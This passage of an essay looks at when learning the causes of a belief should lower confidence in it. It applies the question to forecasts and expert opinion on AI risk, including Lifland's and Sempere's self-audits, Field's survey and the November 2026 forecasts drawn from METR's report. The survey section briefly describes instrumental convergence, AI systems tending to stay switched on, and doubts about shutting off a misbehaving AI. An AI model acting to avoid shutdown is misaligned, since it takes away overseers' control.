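Cohen can't set aside the story of how he came to his belief by pointing out that he has read the arguments, because the Harvard students read them too and reached the opposite verdict. The challenge casts doubt on his ability to weigh the arguments, and weighing them again can't remove that doubt. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person in this position could count it as good luck that their upbringing led them to the right view. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, answers that someone who learns that a hypnotist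 made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a more ordinary case, in which a doctor has just settled on a diagnosis when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should check her work, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient.

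### When should the challenge lower confidence?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that a belief's origin matters in its own right. Some causes of a belief are also good grounds for it, as when he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. When the cause isn't a ground, White thinks the worry comes from disagreement. Very smart, well-informed philosophers reject the distinction Cohen accepts, and that would be just as troubling if Cohen knew nothing about how he came to accept it.

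Vavova replies that people can have reason to distrust a belief even when nobody disagrees with it, as they would if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. In her main example, a participant in an experiment reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, finds the evidence for it overwhelming, and goes home with a puppy for their grandmother. The experimenters then email to say that they had shown half the participants subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data. All the primed participants came to accept that reading, and the experimenters can't disclose who was primed.

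To use invented numbers, suppose the participant started at even odds, and that unprimed readers become convinced 90% of the time if the therapy works and 10% if it doesn't. Before the email, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1, so the participant should be 90% confident. Primed readers always become convinced, whether or not the therapy works. Someone with an even chance of being in the primed half would therefore become convinced 95% of the time if the therapy works and 55% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.7 to 1, so the participant's confidence should fall to 63%. Remembering how compelling the data looked doesn't help, because they would have looked compelling to a primed reader too.

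Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. If Cohen thought Harvard and Oxford trained philosophers equally well, he should be less confident in his view. If he had good reason to think that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that students copied their opinions, while Oxford's were dull, he could keep it.

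DiPaolo and Simpson argue that challenging a belief because of its origins is most useful when it leads someone to suspect indoctrination. If the challenge only reminds people that others disagree, they will usually think they have already taken this into account. DiPaolo and Simpson describe Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. He once took an interest in a feminist book, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for it and his community then reinforced the approved view. Indoctrination, as they describe it, discourages doubts, makes agreement a matter of loyalty, and teaches students to distrust anyone who disagrees. Forbidding a toddler to touch the stove doesn't count, because the child can't yet follow the reasons and the order doesn't stop her from learning to reason later.

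DiPaolo and Simpson go on to argue that indoctrination is anti-reliable by anyone's standards. A Catholic who approves of strict Catholic teaching will still think that children drilled in other religions, or in atheism, are learning falsehoods. They compare holding an indoctrinated belief to believing a headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. A reader who learns the headline's source should conclude that it is probably false.

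The comparison with *The Onion* seems too strong. Its writers make their stories up, so a headline there counts against a claim. Suppose ten communities each drill a different creed into their children, and exactly one creed is true. If the communities are the same size, nine tenths of the children end up with false beliefs. But each community would have taught its creed whether or not it was true, so the teaching has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the ten creeds were equally plausible at the start, a child who realizes this should return to 10% confidence in their creed, but has no reason to go lower. Klement's point about the eight-ball also applies here. DiPaolo and Simpson allow that most of their argument would survive if indoctrination were merely unreliable, and falling from near certainty to 10% is still a large revision.

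Ernest would have trouble finding out whether he was indoctrinated, because good indoctrination is hidden from the person undergoing it and introspection is a poor guide to the causes of any belief. DiPaolo and Simpson, in *The Origin of Belief*, recommend asking family, friends and teachers what they remember, and spending time in unfamiliar communities. They quote the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who left a racist community at eighteen and only then realized that its view of the world rested on false beliefs.

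### Does the challenge undermine every belief?

Every belief has some cause that has nothing to do with its truth. *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* gives an example in which Schechter felt hungry, looked in his fridge and saw that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but it led him to look, and his belief about the bulb is still reasonable. If people had to doubt every belief with an irrelevant cause, they would have almost no beliefs left.

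Vavova avoids this by requiring a positive reason to think one is mistaken, not just the possibility of error. She rejects a stricter rule that would make people lower their confidence whenever they lacked independent proof of their own reliability. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because they would have to set all of them aside and would have nothing left to judge with.

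Schechter thinks that even a carefully restricted principle about irrelevant influences needs something more basic behind it. He proposes that information about origins undermines a belief when it leaves no satisfying explanation of how the person could have got the matter right. The fridge belief easily meets this standard, since he looked at the bulb. Sharon Street's argument about evolution and morality is a harder case. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's mind, and natural selection shaped moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with those truths, a match between the two would be an astonishing coincidence. Street concludes that moral truths don't exist independently in that way, and she doesn't reject the moral beliefs themselves.

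Schechter's test is close to the causal story Yudkowsky asks for. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) requires that story to include why the process is trustworthy. The test also explains why Cohen is worse off than someone looking at a light bulb. Cohen can describe in detail how he came to accept the distinction, but the description would equally fit someone who was wrong.

### Down to induction

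A person who keeps asking the question eventually reaches beliefs that all their other beliefs depend on. One is that the laws of physics will be the same tomorrow, which any forecast of a sunrise assumes. They might defend this belief with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, and defend the razor by saying that it has worked so far. In *A Priori* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that the evidence at the time fitted equally well with the rule that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. The usual objection, that this rule is needlessly complicated, itself relies on Occam's razor.

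The difficulty remains even with probability theory, because the same observations support different predictions under different starting assumptions. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If each ball has a fixed chance of being red, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red.

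Yudkowsky replies that he keeps questioning every assumption, using the mind he has, since he has no other. He asks how well Occam's razor works in practice, and whether the universe looks like one where it would work. He also questions his brain, which evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. That is a reason to doubt it, but natural selection would also have quickly eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience, so he can see how his might be fairly accurate. He admits that this reasoning forms a loop, because he uses his brain and the simplicity of the universe to explain why he trusts both.

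Yudkowsky argues that this differs from ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose a sheet of paper has written on it that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet has no causal connection to any atom. If believing it were a way to learn about helium, people could learn about the universe without observing it. Similarly, anything that casts doubt on the Bible also casts doubt on its claim that God wrote it. He adds that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else, its account of its own origin would deserve serious attention.

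In his hardest case, which he raises himself, Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, and when someone asks why they stick to this rule, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" An ordinary reasoner who has seen a method fail ten times out of ten might give it an 11/12 chance of failing again, while one of these beings might give it a 1/12 chance. When they apply this reasoning to their own rule, they become almost sure it is about to succeed.

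Their circular reasoning is as consistent as Yudkowsky's. In an orderly world his method keeps working and theirs keeps failing, but each side takes its own record as a reason to continue. The evolutionary argument wouldn't move them either, because if they heard that natural selection had always eliminated minds like theirs, they would expect to flourish. So being self-supporting can't be what makes a way of reasoning reliable.

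Both sides agree that these beings' predictions have failed and that ordinary ones have mostly come true, so by the beings' own account their rule has been unreliable so far. The two sides disagree about what this means for future predictions, and more evidence won't settle that, because each side would interpret it by its own rule.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an argument that would persuade them. He compares arguing with a mind that lacks the basic rules of inference to arguing with a rock. He thinks people can use common sense to distinguish a reflective loop from a circular argument, but he gives no exact criterion, and he would need one to refute a sceptic. His reply works better as advice to someone who already learns from experience, because that person can still discover that a habit of thought has a bad record and change it. To anyone who wants a rule that excludes from the start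 minds that don't learn from experience, he offers "Don't be born with a stupid prior", though he doubts it will satisfy philosophers.

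## Asking the question about one's own views on AI risk

In his 2012 essay on causal models, Yudkowsky applies the question to a forecast about AI. Suppose someone notices that they feel sure AI will arrive on 4 March 2029. The forecast might turn out to be correct, but no evidence available in 2012 could have shown that, so some other influence on their brain produced the belief. They can conclude this without identifying the influence.

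The argument works because the date is exact. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the roughly 3,650 days in a decade gives each day less than 0.03%. To raise one day to an even chance, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,650 to 1. Nothing visible in 2012 was that much more likely if AI would arrive on 4 March than if it would arrive on 5 March.

A probability spread over years takes much less evidence to justify than an exact date. Falling computer prices and the progress of current methods affect both when AI arrives and what forecasters expect. These facts can favour the 2030s over the 2090s, and nearer the time they may favour one year over the next. A forecaster still has to check that slower progress would have led them to a later forecast. If they would have said "about fifteen years" whatever they saw, their forecast has no better basis than an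 exact date.

### Raised to trust technology

Yudkowsky has described how he gave up an early belief about AI. In the 1990s he thought that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be moral by nature, because a mind that intelligent would work out what was right and do it. He therefore wanted to build one as fast as possible.

In "Raised in Technophilia" (2008), Yudkowsky traces his attitude toward technology to his childhood. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years ago, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that attacked predictions of worldwide shortages. He learned to see scientists and engineers on one side and the sort of people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines on the other. By the time he came to AI, he distrusted anyone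 who said technology has risks as well as benefits.

Yudkowsky would have had the same childhood however superintelligences behave, so it gave him no evidence about them. Concluding from this that his belief was false would be the genetic fallacy, and noticing the influence of his upbringing isn't what changed his mind. In "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", also from 2008, he says that around 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality, as a fallback in case he was wrong. The fallback let him question the old belief without feeling that everything depended on it. He then conceded bit by bit instead of admitting the mistake at once. The technical work exposed his error, and the fundamental question helped him explain it years later.

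### Sorting one's own doubts

The forecaster Eli Lifland tried the exercise while he was making up his mind. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, he listed the causes of his hesitation about high estimates of near-term AI risk. He called a cause justified if it should affect his probabilities and unjustified if not.

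Some of the unjustified causes were personal. He enjoyed arguing against the consensus around him, and agreeing that AI was the most important problem felt boring. He wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely thing to kill them young. He had joined the movement hoping to save lives in more familiar ways, and he found Yudkowsky's writing bombastic. He also likes being proved right, and people who predict doom never get to enjoy that, because they look foolish if they are wrong and everyone is probably dead if they are right.

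He had also distrusted the people who were worried. If they were AI experts, he suspected that the conclusion was too convenient for them, and if they weren't, he thought they didn't know enough. Because he would have objected either way, his objection was as uninformative as the machine that beeps for every lottery number. He later added, as a correction, that experts and novices could share a bias if both find AI exciting.

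Most of the causes he thought might be justified concerned the reliability of the whole subject. People in the field disagreed deeply about how AI would develop, and many intelligent people outside it weren't convinced. The story also resembles a religious one, with paradise or destruction arriving within a lifetime, though he didn't think this should count for much. Yudkowsky had been overconfident about technological timelines before, which was a reason to discount his estimates a little.

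One item seems to be in the wrong group. Lifland listed his uncertainty about how good the future would be if humanity survived, which affects how much a catastrophe would matter but not how likely one is.

Lifland's exercise is also lopsided, because he mostly looked for the causes of his doubts. Someone who examines only their doubts will tend to become more worried, because any bad causes they find and discount will be causes of doubt. A fair version would give equal attention to the causes of the worry, including friends who share it and the appeal of working on the most important problem in the world. Even then, it would depend on introspection, which is a poor guide to what causes beliefs.

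Lifland has since published forecasts with specific dates. With Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others, he wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress that he and Kokotajlo presented as highly uncertain. Their group, the AI Futures Project, then published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his date for that milestone more than a year earlier. Someone defending a fixed conclusion would have had little reason to push the date back in 2025, so the delay is some evidence that the forecasts respond to what the group learns.

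### Who makes the arguments

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked what had caused the beliefs of a whole community. He put the chance of doom at about 10% and thought the danger important, but was bothered by people who put it at 80% or more.

His first complaint is that a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has worked on the case against. One of his fellow forecasters pointed out that people who think the idea is nonsense rarely spend years refuting it. Newcomers will therefore find the case for danger much better prepared, whether or not the sceptics are right. The same forecaster compared the situation to Christian apologetics, but also to the defence of evolution against creationists, where the better-prepared side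 was correct.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, then reads the case for it and is convinced. If they assume they were 9 times as likely to be convinced if the danger is real as if it isn't, their probability rises to 50%. But perhaps twenty years of full-time work would produce a convincing case 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Being convinced is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and their probability should rise to about 14%.

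Sempere also distrusts the social setting. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates of AI risk. He suspects that leaders there treat high estimates as the rational ones, which rewards newcomers for agreeing. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people and thought separating participants from their normal lives made them easier to persuade of anything, true or false. An instructor told him the camp had tried to reduce this after 2019.

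Sempere's third worry is that much of the case dates from the 2000s, when its proponents imagined AI systems quite unlike today's neural networks. Facts about today's systems can't have shaped those early arguments, and he isn't sure which of the arguments still apply.

A commenter who thinks the risk is very high answered each point. They argued that the arguments are old enough that both sides have searched hard, and that an imbalance of effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Anyone can also examine the arguments directly. The commenter thought there was more social pressure to dismiss the risk than to believe in it, since most people find the idea of AI killing everyone absurd, and that having peers to discuss the idea with makes it possible to weigh it properly. They also thought neural networks increase the danger because their makers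 have so little control over what goes on inside them.

Another commenter had already discounted the experts' high estimates for reasons like Sempere's, and had ended up near 5%. A third asked why the number was 5% and not 0.1%, and suspected that people say 5% when they mean they can't rule something out. If so, the number comes from a habit of speech, and people would give the same one for many different levels of danger.

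The commenter is right that people can examine the arguments for themselves, but these arguments aren't proofs, and Sempere questions the reader's sense that they are convincing. It seems reasonable to discount that feeling and still check any particular claim that evidence could settle. Sempere saw the risk of going further, writing that he might have put himself in a position where no argument from others could change his mind, and that putting his unease into words might have led him to rationalize it.

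### Sceptics have causes too

An engineer whose savings depend on an AI company has a reason to call the danger of AI overstated whether or not it is, so the engineer's opinion is weak evidence by itself. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because their careers depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed both groups. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement, average agreement with the statement "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

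Those averages are roughly what you would expect from the groups' interests. But people who fear AI are also more likely to go into safety research, so the opinion may have come before the job. Industry staff also rejected the claim that safety work wastes time a little more firmly than academics did, which doesn't fit a simple financial explanation. With only 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, though, small differences mean little.

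Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well.

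People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. They were also less likely to believe that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, with a slightly stronger correlation of −0.30. Familiarity had almost no connection with whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that they should.

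Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the first article silly will stop reading. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of theology are probably more religious than average. The survey would show a similar link between familiarity and concern whether or not AI is dangerous, so the link is not evidence that either side is right. Self-selection may also have distorted it, since most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

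Field's study included an experiment, which avoids part of this problem because participants were randomly assigned one of four short passages to read. Three were about the dangers of technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. Only 87 people reached this stage of the study, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of book-length arguments.

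People with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, although they had the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Anyone who had dismissed them as salesmen would have made worse predictions. But a leader who always promises rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast, so one such period can't show that the promises respond to evidence. These forecasts were also about how fast AI would improve, not how dangerous it is.

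### Three reports in November 2026

In November 2026, three organisations gave the public reasons to expect very powerful AI soon. A reader following the news could easily have taken these as three separate confirmations.

The first was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

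Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old rate of improvement, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

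Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

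They answer the fundamental question openly, naming the METR report as their biggest single source. They took from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, in proportional terms, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.) Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model, so the finding was surprising enough that it ought to change their forecast.

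Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original model relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. By August they had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The November forecast has inputs besides METR's estimate. One method extrapolates Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI carries out, and gives late 2027. Another extrapolates people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. Such reports can be wrong. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer. The earliest date, February 2027, depends most on METR's estimate, because it comes from adjusting the group's existing model to match that estimate.

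Other commentary from the same week draws on the same source. Cotra (2026) works at METR, but she based *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on the public report and hadn't seen the unredacted one. She thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's findings and says they led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) METR's companion document, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out of the same investigation and used the same private data.

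The third forecast came from Sentinel, a forecasting group. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One story with the same headline, reported on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. It is unclear how much METR's report influenced Sentinel's revision. The timing is consistent with Sentinel either responding to the report or reaching its own conclusion from the same year of progress.

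To illustrate double counting with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and thinks METR's finding favours this by 4 to 1.

- **The reader counts three independent sources, each worth 4 to 1.** The odds go from 1 to 4 up to 64 to 4, or 94%.
- **The other two only pass on METR's finding.** The odds rise to 4 to 4, or 50%.
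- **The AI Futures Project's other inputs add 1.5 to 1, and Sentinel adds nothing.** The odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60%.

If Sentinel had separate evidence worth 4 to 1, the last figure would become 86%. The reader would need to know Sentinel's reasons before choosing between 60% and 86%.

Treating METR's estimate and the AI Futures Project's forecast as independent evidence is like counting everyone who watched Sotala's vampire-bat documentary as a separate witness. The forecast does add something, because the AI Futures Project worked out implications of METR's estimate that a reader may not have seen. But if METR has misjudged Anthropic's pace, the forecast contains the same error, and agreement between the two can't reveal it.

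METR's evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the missing material. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment, and reading more articles about the report won't change that. They would learn more from measurements of other companies' models, where METR's estimate fell to 1.4.
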